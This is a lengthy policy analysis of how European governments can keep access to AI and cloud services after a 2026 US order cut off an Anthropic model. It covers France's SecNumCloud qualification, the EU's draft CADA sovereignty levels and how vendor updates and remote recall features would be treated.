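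One order that lasted less than three weeks is little evidence of how often this will happen. Its harm was also limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have built anything essential on it. A longer order against a model that ministries had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive.

The next order might also be easier to impose. In June American customers lost access to the models too, which gave them a reason to press for the order's withdrawal. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. If developers build such checks, Washington could exclude foreigners without affecting Americans, and would probably face less domestic pressure to back down.

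### European reactions

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded cautiously, saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He called the episode another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint European investment in chips and models on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Because an order from Washington would override a contract,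 access would depend mainly on the trade threats.

Building European models would also take longer than the comparison with Airbus may suggest. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity for new competitors. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argued that one European supplier would not be enough, and that nobody should count on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. For Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, sovereignty meant the more modest goal of being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require Europe to make all of it.

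Governments also looked for ways to keep their access to American models. After the order, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a channel for restoring access to vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. Washington has promised at least one partner, the United Arab Emirates, continued access to American chips as long as the country keeps to agreed security terms, and in spring 2026 officials called that promise "ironclad". But the promise does not cover hosted models, and it has no basis in statute, so a later administration could withdraw it.

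## SecNumCloud, the French qualification

France has tried to guard against American access to data and an American cutoff of service by setting conditions for cloud providers. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, examines individual cloud services and awards the SecNumCloud qualification to those that meet its requirements. The current version of the requirements, 3.2, is in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), and its main addition is protection against non-European law.

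The qualification is open to several kinds of service, which differ in how much the provider runs. A provider may rent out only computing power and storage, offer a platform on which customers run their own applications, or supply a finished application such as email. The provider chooses which services to submit and must meet every requirement for those. It can still sell other services without the qualification, so buying from a qualified company does not guarantee a qualified service. ANSSI tells customers to make sure the contract describes the service as qualified.

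### How the audit works

An independent evaluator checks the service against 263 requirements, divided into about 1,200 control points, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel*. The evaluator follows a grid that sets the minimum checks for each requirement, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by the certification body LSTI. ANSSI then reviews the evaluator's work and can demand more checks before deciding whether to grant the qualification.

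Before the evaluation, the provider must also hire an approved security auditor to try to break into the control panels that customers use. If the service is a finished application, the auditor also attacks the ordinary user interface and reads the source code of security functions such as login.

Preparation, audits and paperwork usually take a provider two to three years. The qualification then lasts three years, and auditors re-examine a third of its scope each year. A major change that could affect the service requires another independent review. If the provider loses the qualification, its customers can end their contracts without penalty.

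An ANSSI official, Renan Choyer, told LeMagIT in mid-2026 that 11 companies were qualified and about three times as many were in the process of qualifying. He expected numbers to rise faster because companies can now qualify a service that runs on an already qualified platform.

### Who has to use a qualified service

In *SecNumCloud, S3NS et la peur américaine*, Kabouya recalls that the July 2021 government circular "Cloud au centre" made the cloud the default for the French state's new digital services but required qualified cloud services for sensitive data. Departments did not always comply. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that the state was struggling to impose qualified hosting on its own administration.

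In August 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made the policy a legal obligation. His order makes SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory when the state places its most sensitive data with private cloud companies, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026). The order implements SREN, a French law on regulating the digital space.

The obligation depends on the data, so public bodies can still buy cloud services from American companies for data it doesn't cover. Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear in the cloud catalogue of UGAP, the central purchasing body, although French suppliers account for 70% of its sales. Orders through the catalogue came to €84 million in 2025 and €52 million in the first half of 2026.

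Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the obligation more broadly, as also covering operators of vital infrastructure. Thales, a French defence and technology group, has a commercial interest in a broad reading because S3NS, its joint venture with Google, sells a qualified service.

Health records and government documents marked "Diffusion Restreinte" (restricted) are subject to legal requirements beyond the SecNumCloud qualification, and the customer has to assess these separately.

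### Who may own and control the provider

Section 19.6 of version 3.2 requires the provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. Companies based outside the EU may not directly or indirectly hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights individually, or more than 39% together.

A small shareholder can still control a company through special rights. Section 19.6 therefore bars non-EU shareholders, alone or together, from having the right under a contract or the company's articles to veto decisions or appoint most members of its governing bodies.

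These tests aim at immunity from foreign law, since a minority shareholder without special rights normally doesn't control the customer data that an American warrant might demand. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?* quotes ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, as calling the rules on the provider's location and capital "the only identified means" so far of covering the risk from non-European law. Those rules would exclude the European sovereign clouds sold by Amazon and Microsoft, however carefully the companies separate them from their American operations.

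The immunity may be incomplete, because section 19.6 does not forbid the provider from having an American branch. Version 3.2 requires the provider to list the remaining risks from foreign laws that allow the collection of customers' data without their consent, and to share its assessment with any customer who asks. Kabouya cites a 2022 legal study by the Dutch cybersecurity centre, which found that the risk exists but is not automatic. It depends on shareholdings, control rights and how independently the company operates in practice.

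A qualified provider may use American suppliers, but those suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. The same rule covers technical records such as administrators' identities, system logs and access settings.

The supplier must also guarantee the provider's operating autonomy, unless the supplier is qualified too. This is the main protection against a cutoff. ANSSI defines operating autonomy as the ability to maintain the service with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. Neither company has to be European, so two American firms could satisfy the wording even though one US government order might stop both. The definition also sets no minimum time that the provider must be able to manage without its usual supplier.

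### Remote maintenance, administrators and updates

The ownership rules would achieve little if an engineer in Seattle could log in and copy files or shut the service down. Version 3.2 therefore requires the provider to store and process customers' data in the EU and to administer and monitor the service from there. The provider may offer customer support from outside the EU, but it must list the tasks involved, and it must control and supervise that access from within the EU.

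The provider is always responsible for the administrators of the underlying infrastructure. These administrators must use dedicated terminals and strong multi-factor authentication, and their control panels must not be accessible from a public network.

Anyone who repairs the infrastructure remotely must either pass a background check or connect through a secure gateway while a vetted employee watches in real time. That employee can ask for explanations or block an action. The provider logs the work and withdraws access when it ends. Technical support can access a customer's data only with the customer's explicit consent.

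Software needs separate controls because an update can change a system without anybody logging in. The provider must be able to inspect every incoming update in an isolated zone, check that it is authentic and harmless, and delete it if necessary. It must test changes before they reach customers and keep earlier versions so it can rebuild the system as it stood on a given date. It must also be able to inspect outgoing material, such as billing records and error logs, and remove anything that could expose customers' data.

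If the provider follows these rules, a foreign supplier can offer an update but cannot install it, and has no approved channel for sending an unsupervised shutdown command. Thales says S3NS sends every Google update to a quarantine system that holds no customer data, takes the code apart with automated tools and compares the new version's behaviour with the old one's. With an average of five million system components updated each year, people can examine very little of the code themselves, so a well-hidden malicious function might get through.

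Version 3.2 also requires the provider to have maintenance contracts that give it security updates, and to keep its software licences valid throughout the service. If the US government forbade an American supplier to renew these contracts or licences, the machines could go on running, but the provider would struggle to keep meeting ANSSI's requirements.

### What ANSSI says the label does not cover

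ANSSI qualified S3NS in December 2025, and critics objected that a service built on Google's software had obtained the state's highest mark of trust. Strubel replied in a post on 6 January 2026 that the qualification protects against cyberattacks, foreign law and disloyal employees, and prevents a "kill switch". But he wrote that it does not mean a provider can operate "in complete autarky" over the long term (Clubic, *Le patron de l'ANSSI répond aux critiques sur la qualification SecNumCloud*).

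LeMagIT reports that S3NS and Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology, could keep their services working for six to twelve months without American updates. It gives no source or test for this estimate. The services would be at risk sooner, because attackers could exploit any newly discovered flaw that the provider couldn't fix. SecNumCloud therefore protects much better against a sudden shutdown than against slow degradation.

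Strubel argued that every cloud provider depends on foreign technology. Processors, operating systems and databases contain parts that Europe does not fully control, and nobody could maintain all the necessary open-source software alone. If the United States cut off access to GitHub and other American-hosted open-source repositories, he wrote, security would suffer everywhere. He is right that no provider is fully independent, but some depend on foreign technology more than others. European programmers can repair open-source software themselves if they have the skill and time, whereas a provider using Google's software relies mainly on Google. Strubel accepted that services built on American technology are probably more exposed.

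Sylvain Rutten, a consultant who shares the critics' view, wrote in a post that the result is a "cloud of obedience" if essential software, support and updates remain under American influence, even with French owners and French data centres. Strubel calls qualified services sovereign "without the slightest doubt", and describes SecNumCloud as a cybersecurity tool that was never meant to serve industrial policy. The two men mean different things by "sovereign". S3NS can claim European location, ownership and operation, but its technology is American.

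Even with the qualification, customers have to trust the European provider. ANSSI warns that SecNumCloud gives no strong technical guarantee against the provider reading their data, only contractual commitments, and advises customers who want more protection to encrypt the data with keys they control. Such encryption protects stored files better than prompts. Strubel says encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act, because a cloud provider that processes data will sooner or later have access to the key.

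### What the qualification covers when a model runs on the platform

A French ministry that wants to use a language model on sensitive files could rent qualified computing power and install the weights itself. The audit would then cover the machines, the network and the provider's staff, while the ministry would be responsible for the model, as for any other software it installed.

The ministry could instead buy a managed service, in which the provider runs the model and the ministry only sends prompts. The service is qualified only if the provider included it in the scope that ANSSI approved. Otherwise, the provider can still truthfully say that the model runs on qualified infrastructure, even though the evaluator never examined the software that receives the prompts. Whaller, a French maker of collaboration tools, already advertises that its DONJON product is qualified as a whole and not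 merely hosted on a qualified cloud (Whaller, 2025).

Even when a model service is within scope, the audit covers the service's security. Version 3.2 contains no requirements specific to AI and no test of whether a model gives dangerous answers. The duty to check that updates are harmless presumably also applies to new weights, but it would be hard to fulfil. Engineers can take an ordinary program apart to see what it does, but they cannot yet reliably predict a model's behaviour in every situation by inspecting its weights.

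Several qualifications cover platforms on which a customer could run a model. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) covers S3NS's infrastructure, container and platform services. Thales, describing that qualification, listed managed AI services among the additions still to come. Boero's *Cocorico, le même jour qu'OVHcloud, Numspot qualifie son cloud IaaS SecNumCloud* (2026) reports that Numspot, another French provider, announced on 1 September 2026 that its infrastructure service had qualified. Goodtech's *SecNumCloud* (2026) says the qualification opens the way to critical AI projects, but a model service built on Numspot's infrastructure would still need its own qualification. Scaleway, also French, was still waiting for its qualification in October 2026.

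ANSSI updates its official catalogue of qualified services at least once a month. A buyer should check that the model service itself is listed there, since a provider's listing may cover only its infrastructure.

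## The EU's proposed sovereignty levels for cloud and AI

SecNumCloud applies only in France. The planned EU-wide equivalent is the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), the certificate that divided France and the Netherlands. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been drafting it for years, but the EU has still not adopted it, with or without the ownership tests France wanted.

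The European Commission now argues that a cybersecurity certificate can cover technical security but is unsuited to questions of sovereignty. It plans to resume work on EUCS and deal with ownership and control in CADA instead.

In its 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework, the Commission had already set eight sovereignty criteria for a tender to supply it with cloud services. According to *Cloud*, it awarded the work in April 2026 to four consortia made up mostly of European providers, and it wants other public bodies to follow its example. They can currently choose whether to do so, but CADA would bind public buyers throughout the EU.

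### How a service would get its level

CADA would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Level 1 would be the minimum for public buyers, and levels 2 to 4 would be for activities that matter to public order.

Each government would have a year from CADA's entry into force to identify those activities, in fields such as energy, health, policing and defence, and to choose a level for each. Under Article 29 it would have to consider how sensitive the data is, what harm unlawful foreign access could do, and what would happen if the service stopped. It would repeat the assessment at least every two years. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. An office whose current service did not meet the chosen level would have up to 12 months to switch to one that did.

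A World Trade Organization agreement commits the EU to opening public purchasing to foreign suppliers, but it allows an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. The Commission emphasizes public order because it relies on that exception to justify excluding some American providers from some contracts.

A provider can assess itself for level 1. For the higher levels it must hire an independent auditor. The auditor must not have carried out such an audit for the same provider in the previous ten years, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The authority in the provider's home country then has 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other member states have another 60 to object. If they can't agree, the Commission can decide. A recognised service keeps its level across the EU, subject to a yearly review. The levels are cumulative, so a service that fails any requirement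 of a lower level can't qualify for a higher one.

Article 30 lets public buyers depart from these rules if no recognised service can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a ministry that needs something only one American model can do might use it to buy that model even if it has no recognised level. The ministry is not allowed to write the tender narrowly to get that result.

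The levels apply only to cloud services. A ministry that installs an AI model's weights on its own servers is buying software, so the levels would probably not apply to that purchase.

### How much each level would cover

The Commission expects about 70% of government data to need level 1, 20% to need level 2 and 9% to need level 3, according to *Cloud*. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that the Commission's estimate for level 4 is 1% of public services. These are rough planning figures, and the sources apply them to different things. *Cloud* refers to data, the Mondaq article on compliance tiers refers to services, and Mondaq's commentary on the June order applies the 70% to workloads. No government has yet done the assessments that would determine the real shares.

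| Level | Ownership of the provider | Staff | Software from outside the EU | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any, if the provider is established in the EU | Some support may come from outside the EU | Allowed | 70% |
| 2 | Any, with safeguards against foreign control | In the EU | Allowed if the provider blocks remote features | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, except from recognised countries | EU citizens in the EU | Allowed if the provider blocks remote features | 9% |
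| 4 | No foreign control | EU citizens in the EU | Allowed only if no foreign company or state has effective control over it | 1% |

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the detailed tests. Annex II contains the criteria, and Annex III lists evidence auditors should ask for, though they may ask for more.

Level 1 is mainly about location. The provider must keep its infrastructure and its customers' data, including records of how they use the service, in the EU unless the customer explicitly asks otherwise. The ministry's American-owned provider in Frankfurt could meet these conditions, so the ministry could keep using an American model that the developer updates and can withdraw at any time.

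One criterion could exclude American providers even from level 1. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that no law or practice in the controlling country requires it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before attackers are known to have exploited them. Anthropic's promise in June to notify the US government quickly of serious jailbreaks probably doesn't break this rule, because the company presented it as voluntary. If Congress made such reports compulsory, and if jailbreaks count as software vulnerabilities, American companies hosting their own models might fail level 1.

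### Level 2: preventing a cutoff

Level 2 is the first to address cutoffs explicitly. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner cannot restrict its ability to deliver the service, and that no foreign government or company can access customers' data. It must also show that the possibility of foreign disruption or degradation "is prevented". Foreign control must not oblige the provider to apply another country's sanctions or embargoes, unless these are legitimate under EU or national law.

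That is hard for a subsidiary whose parent faces prosecution at home if it disobeys. A promise to fight in court, such as Microsoft's, would probably not be enough, because Annex III calls for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data or disruption. The German subsidiary would probably need its own administrators, its own copy of the software, and directors the parent could not overrule.

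The subsidiary would also have to tell the ministry about every such request and confirm that it had refused. But if an American court issues the parent a warrant with a gag order, the subsidiary may never learn of the request.

Lawyers writing for Mondaq think that American companies with separate European structures may reach level 2, or potentially level 3. But one recital in the draft, an introductory paragraph explaining the law's purpose, states that the special versions cloud companies have launched for Europe do not solve the problems of foreign law and possible disruption. If that is right, American providers would have to change those products to pass level 2.

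Other criteria cover the software, and they apply to European-owned providers too. The provider must keep a complete inventory of its software components. If a company outside the EU supplies and owns a component, the provider must "block any remote features that could materially tamper with or disrupt" a device, system or other software, "including during updates". The same requirement applies to open-source software, whoever wrote it. Auditors must be able to examine the source code of the foreign components that matter for security.

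The provider also needs a plan for replacing a foreign component if its supplier fails or a foreign government restricts it. Under Annex III, the provider has to identify and test an alternative, or at least a fallback that offers basic functions. An AI service would presumably need a second model ready. A customer with such a plan on 12 June 2026 could have switched from Fable 5 more quickly, though perhaps to a weaker model.

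Level 2 would also limit how much a foreign developer learns from the use of its model. Technical support would have to start and take place in the EU. Nobody would be allowed to send the service's data outside the EU or use it to train an AI system operated by a foreign company. For example, a developer in California could not train its filters on the ministry's prompts.

### Level 3: European control, with exceptions

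At level 3, no foreign state or company may control the provider or the subcontractors involved in the service. CADA's test is who can actually direct the company, whereas SecNumCloud sets fixed limits on foreign shareholdings. Auditors would trace every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes and look for vetoes, rights to appoint directors, and loans that give the lender influence.

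They would also look at business relationships. A very important long-term supply agreement can count as control if it comes with structural links and gives the supplier power over management similar to what shares would give. A German operator that depended entirely on one American developer would therefore need to be careful about what it signed. Under a note in Annex III, a joint venture with a foreign company can still qualify, which seems to leave room for companies like S3NS.

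Staff must be EU citizens. Outside firms that provide technical support must be free of foreign control, so an American developer's Paris office could not support the service even if all its engineers were French.

Under CADA, a European provider with a subsidiary in another country must also separate the two, and the subsidiary must have no access to customers' data or the systems that hold it. This would help a German provider with an American subsidiary. But the criterion mentions only subsidiaries, so a provider with a New York branch might remain exposed to American courts.

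Article 18 contains the exception to the ownership rule. (Annex II refers to Article 19, apparently by mistake, since that article is about self-assessment.) The Commission could recognise a foreign country, and providers under that country's control could then apply for level 3 if they had the same safeguards as at level 2. The country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, and would have to keep its market and public contracts open to European cloud companies. It also could not have measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, or that compel a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.

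On a strict reading, the United States cannot qualify, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets it impose such sanctions and the June 2026 order impeded the supply of a state-of-the-art model. However, *Cloud* reports that the German news site netzpolitik.org thinks the proposal still leaves room for American companies.

The worry is reasonable because the strict reading may be unworkable. Most countries, including Britain, Japan and Switzerland, with which the Commission discussed its plans, have some power to make their companies obey sanctions. To recognise any of them, the Commission might have to consider how a country is likely to use its powers, not only whether it has them. If the Commission came under political pressure, it could then apply the same test to the United States, although the member states would have a say through a committee.

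### Level 4: no foreign effective control

Level 4 keeps the ownership rule but removes the exception for recognised countries. Providers at levels 2 and 3 may use foreign software if they block the supplier's remote features, but at level 4 they must show that no foreign company or state has "effective control" over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of their software.

Annex II defines effective control broadly, to include the ability to materially influence a component's technical evolution, maintenance priorities, long-term continuity and "security remediation" (fixing security flaws). A foreign supplier that alone decides when to fix its product therefore has effective control over it, even if it cannot connect to the customer's machines.

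Patching is still desirable under CADA, and under Annex III providers are expected to apply updates to open-source software without undue delay. The concern at level 4 is dependence on a foreign company for patches, which is mainly a problem with proprietary software.

### Whether a model counts as software

How these rules affect an AI developer depends on whether CADA counts a model as a software component, which the draft does not clearly settle.

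Recital 10 includes on-demand access to remotely hosted AI systems in the definition of a cloud service. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) accordingly tells clients that the proposal covers such systems. But the recital counts only making the system available as part of the service and excludes the AI system itself "and its underlying model."

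Other parts of the text suggest that the drafters distinguished models from software. CADA borrows its definition of software from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. That law describes software as computer code, whereas a model's weights are numbers that code uses. Article 32, on how public buyers should score European technology, lists "software" and "models" separately. In Annex III, the evidence for checking that nobody has misused customers' data for training includes a model's name, version and training sources, but the list of evidence for the software supply chain doesn't mention models.

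An auditor could reasonably ask about the AI model when assessing a service. Recital 10 defines the service, and although model weights are not themselves a cloud service, they could be a component of one, as a database program is. It would be odd to check every minor code library for foreign control and ignore the file that determines the service's answers. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, the Commission presented the framework as one for providers of both cloud and AI services.

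The law's wording favours not counting model weights as software, although its purpose favours including them. The program that loads the weights and answers requests is software on any reading, as is any code that checks a licence or receives commands from the developer.

### What this would mean for a recall

Suppose an American developer wants to be able to recall a version of its model that turns out to be dangerous, so it builds a daily check into the software that runs the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the software shuts the model down.

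At level 1, the daily check would probably be lawful as long as it sent no customer data out of the EU. At levels 2 and 3, it looks like a remote feature that could disrupt the service, and the operator in Frankfurt would have to block it. This would hold even if the weights fell outside the rules, because the check is code. Level 4 would prohibit it too, since the levels are cumulative.

This is an interpretation of a draft, and CADA does not define "remote feature". CADA contains no exception for safety recalls, even one that the EU's AI Act might require. Its exception for measures that are legitimate under EU law covers foreign sanctions and similar restrictions, not remote features.

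The developer could still ask the operator to shut the model down. It might also be able to send a recall notice that took effect only when someone in Frankfurt confirmed it. Annex II requires controls that block remote features, and a mandatory confirmation could count as such a control. Annex III seems stricter, since it requires evidence that there is "no use of any remote features" capable of disruption. An auditor who read it literally might require the operator to remove the recall function.

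Shutting down the whole service would clearly be a material disruption, but filter updates are harder to classify. Adding one newly discovered jailbreak to a filter might affect hardly any of the ministry's prompts. If such changes are not material, the ban might not cover them. An operator that wanted to be sure of passing its audit would probably still inspect each change before installing it, as S3NS does with Google's updates.

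An American model's eligibility for level 4 depends on whether its weights count as software. If they do, the developer's control over future versions and safety fixes counts against the provider, and a proprietary American model could hardly qualify. If they don't, a European operator might run an American model at level 4, provided that its software for running the model was free of foreign effective control. The most sensitive public services could then depend on a foreign model that its developer could neither stop nor repair directly.

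A model with published weights might qualify on either reading. European engineers could maintain their own copy, and the American developer would have no further influence over it. But the developer did control the original design, and the draft does not specify whether past control matters.

The sovereignty levels could also put pressure on developers to change their contract terms. Under Annex III, level 3 requires evidence that a foreign supplier has not imposed unjustified licensing restrictions. For example, a developer might want the right to end a customer's licence if the customer used the model for mass surveillance. The Commission has not explained whether such a term would be justified.

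### Hardware

Annex II excludes hardware from the criteria. A service could therefore reach level 4 while running entirely on American chips, if it met the other requirements. The US government could block the supply of replacements. The installed chips would keep working, but an otherwise entirely European service could lose capacity over several years.

The exclusion is not quite complete, because firmware, the code built into a device to control it, is software. Annex III expects providers to check firmware changes for remote features.

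Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would also have to give some credit for European hardware and software when they compare bids. The draft suggests that European added value could count for at most 15 of 120 points, and these points must not decide the contract.

### The negotiations

Both the European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, must agree to CADA. On 11 November 2026 the two members leading Parliament's work, van Lanschot and the Spanish conservative Diego Solier, presented their proposed changes in a draft report, which is not Parliament's final position. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* quotes van Lanschot asking whether a ministry, a hospital or an electricity grid operator might be the next body to be switched off after a court.

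The draft report keeps the four levels, according to Matheson. It warns that providers could engage in "label shopping", and calls for common standards and accredited auditors so that a level means the same in every country. Under the Commission's version, each provider chooses and pays its own auditor, so the concern has some basis.

techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, by the British technology industry's trade association, describes two further changes. A fixed EU list would replace each government's own decision about which sectors need which level. Private companies in highly critical sectors would also have to assess whether any of their cloud-based activities need level 2 or above. In the Commission's version, such companies may make this assessment but don't have to unless the Commission later requires it.

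Extending the levels to private companies in sectors such as energy, transport and banking would matter to AI developers, because public bodies are only part of their European market. If a grid operator decided that its AI service needed level 2, the ban on remote features would apply to that service too. The proposed duty covers only the critical activity, so the operator could still use an ordinary hosted model for its other work.

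According to techUK, the proposed changes are mainly about centralising how the rules are interpreted, extending them to private companies and making data centres more sustainable. The clauses on remote features and effective control could also change after CADA is adopted. The Commission would have to review both annexes at least every 18 months and could amend them itself, unless Parliament or the Council objected. It could use that power to define a remote feature, decide whether weights count as software, or add an exception for safety recalls.

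The target for final adoption of CADA is late 2027, according to Mondaq. Most of it would apply a year after it enters into force, so the levels would probably not bind public buyers before late 2028. Offices that then had to change provider could take up to another year to do so.

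## American models run by European operators or without a connection

American cloud companies are selling sovereign products in Europe without waiting for CADA. These products follow three designs. In the first, the American company runs a separate European region, a group of data centres kept apart from the rest of its cloud. In the second, a European company runs the American company's software under licence. In the third, an air-gapped system runs on the customer's own site.

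| Design | Machines | Administrator accounts | Encryption keys | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate region | The American company's European data centres | Its staff in the EU | Provider or customer | The American company writes and installs them |
| European operator | Data centres that the operator runs | The operator's staff | Customer | The American company writes them and the operator decides whether to install them |
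| Air-gapped site | The customer's building | The customer or a contractor it chooses | Customer | Somebody carries them in and the customer decides whether to install them |

Individual products vary, and a developer must also agree to make its model available in a given design.

### A separate region that the American company runs

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is in Brandenburg, Germany. Consensus Drift's *European Digital Sovereignty*, a mid-2025 essay on how American cloud companies were responding to Europe, describes it as physically and logically separate from Amazon's other regions. Only staff living in the EU control its operations and data. It has its own security centre, a locally incorporated parent company with managers in the EU, and an advisory board legally required to act in the sovereign cloud's interest. Amazon has committed €7.8 billion to the project through 2040.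 Chavez adds that the company is gradually moving from staffing it with EU residents to staffing it only with EU citizens.

These arrangements make it harder for Amazon staff in Seattle to interfere unnoticed. But Amazon still owns the business and writes its software. According to LeMagIT's *S3NS ouvre une « région » en Allemagne, aussi pour la continuité d'activité* (2026), Amazon is the only hyperscaler that has kept full control of its technology in all its sovereign products. No independent company can therefore refuse an Amazon update. Consensus Drift gave all three hyperscalers a warning mark for operating autonomy because they were still subject to American law and their technical safeguards were untested.

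Google and Microsoft also sell extra controls on their ordinary European data centres. Microsoft promises to keep customer and support data within the EU. Google lets customers store their encryption keys outside its systems and approve or deny each attempt to access their data. S3NS, the Thales and Google joint venture, sells a version called CRYPT3NS, in which Google runs the machines and S3NS manages the keys.

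If the Frankfurt ministry used Gemini, Google's main family of models, on Google's own machines, the weights would never leave Google's control. When Amazon hosts Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the weights are on Amazon's machines, so Anthropic depends on Amazon to withdraw a model. Amazon did this in June, when it withdrew Fable 5 in every region at Anthropic's request.

A separate region has its own list of services, so a model that Amazon offers in its ordinary Frankfurt region may be missing in Brandenburg. A buyer should check that the exact version it wants is available there.

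### What Microsoft's pledges would do on the day of an order

According to Chavez, Microsoft has also promised European governments that it will challenge orders to suspend its European operations, put those operations under European oversight, and offer encryption with keys that customers hold. It keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if an order forced Microsoft to stop service.

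If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving the German ministry, Microsoft could challenge the order in court that day, but the ministry would keep its service only if a judge quickly suspended the order. Microsoft's pledge to sue still has some value, since it commits a rich company with experienced American lawyers to a case that the ministry might struggle to bring itself.

European overseers could ask to see the order and check that Microsoft cut off no more than the order required, but they could not release the American parent company from its duty to obey.

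Customer-held keys would keep the ministry's stored files confidential but would not keep any service running. If a service stopped, the ministry would lose access to any files stored there that it had not copied elsewhere, even though it still held the keys.

The Swiss copy of the code is the pledge that most directly addresses what happens after a cutoff. Consensus Drift calls it a "dead man's switch", a device that acts by itself when its operator stops responding, but the arrangement would be less automatic than that. Somebody would have to release the code, build working software from it, install it on suitable machines and move the ministry's data there. Microsoft's data centres might be unavailable, because the order could forbid the company to provide them.

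None of this could happen immediately. A company that already ran Microsoft's software on separate machines would be in a much better position than one starting from nothing, because it could keep its existing system running and use the code to repair it over the following months.

The pledge would be stronger if an independent custodian held the code and the partners already had the right to use it. If Microsoft had to approve the release first, an order could forbid that approval. The pledge covers Microsoft's code, so a developer such as OpenAI, whose models Microsoft hosts, would have to agree separately before anyone stored its weights in Switzerland. Without that agreement, the ministry might eventually recover its databases and email but not its AI model.

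### European companies that run American software

S3NS operates a copy of Google's cloud in three data centres in the Paris region. The qualified service, PREMI3NS, has its own computing, storage and network equipment. Thales owns most of S3NS. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's report, puts Google's share at about 20%. The president of S3NS, Hélène Bringer, says Google has no voting rights in running the company, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud public : S3NS dévoile son offre SecNumCloud à Paris*.

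The operating staff work in France and are European nationals. According to Wavestone's guide *IA de confiance avec S3NS* (2026), Google has certified them to run its technology but has no access to the systems or to customers' data. S3NS and Google helped write the guide, so it is partly a sales document, although SecNumCloud's audits cover many of the same points. S3NS managers told Patience that they would reject an American request for data, and that Google has no technical means of taking it.

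S3NS customers pay about 20% more than they would on Google's own cloud and get fewer services. In February 2026 S3NS offered 27 services, which its chief executive, Cyprien Falque, estimated would meet 60% to 70% of customers' needs.

Microsoft has two comparable partners. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini founded in 2022, was still seeking SecNumCloud qualification in March 2026, according to cloudmagazin (2026). Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs services based on Microsoft's Azure cloud for the German federal administration. Germany's C5 standard covers technical security but not immunity from foreign law, so Delos has no certificate equivalent to SecNumCloud.

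Thales is extending its arrangement with Google to Germany. Google Cloud (2026) announced in May that a new German company, wholly owned by Thales, would operate a second region, which was due to open fully by the end of the year. The French and German regions are meant to back each other up, which would help after a fire or a power failure but much less if Google stopped supplying updates, since both run Google's software.

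### How a Google update reaches S3NS

If Google's engineers find a security flaw in their database software and write a fix, Google can install it itself in its own cloud. Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, describes a longer process in an article by Thales.

S3NS intercepts the update and sends it to the quarantine environment, a separate cloud that customers do not use. If the update contained a command to copy files or shut down the service, running it there would not expose customers' files or interrupt their service.

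Automated tools then open each binary, the file of instructions that the machines run, and check it against security criteria. S3NS also has access to Google's source code, the version that programmers write and read, and Falque says this access is in real time. Source code is far easier to understand than a binary, but inspecting it alone would not be enough, because somebody could add a hidden function while converting it into a binary.

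S3NS then runs the new version and compares its behaviour with the old one's. It would probably notice if the corrected database tried to contact an unfamiliar address, but it could easily miss a function designed to do nothing until a certain date.

S3NS only then decides whether to install the update on the systems its customers use. Vuillard says that S3NS can refuse and that Google cannot install the update anyway. Equipment in the data centres monitors communications with the outside world, and security teams at S3NS and Thales watch for abnormal behaviour.

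Thales does not say how long a routine update takes. The "one month" that S3NS executives mention is the time needed to launch a new service. Google first delivers the service to S3NS's machines. S3NS then trains its staff and assesses the security risks, and ANSSI must qualify the service before customers can use it. The process took about six months for the first services. Falque expects it to take about one month in future, because S3NS can now do the risk analysis itself and present it to ANSSI.

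Routine updates must usually move much faster, because the company has about 200 employees and five million components change each year, an average of nearly ten a minute.

Any delay in installing a security update leaves S3NS exposed to a flaw that Google has already fixed in its public cloud, and attackers may study the fix to learn about the flaw. Permanently refusing an update could also become awkward, since later updates may depend on it.

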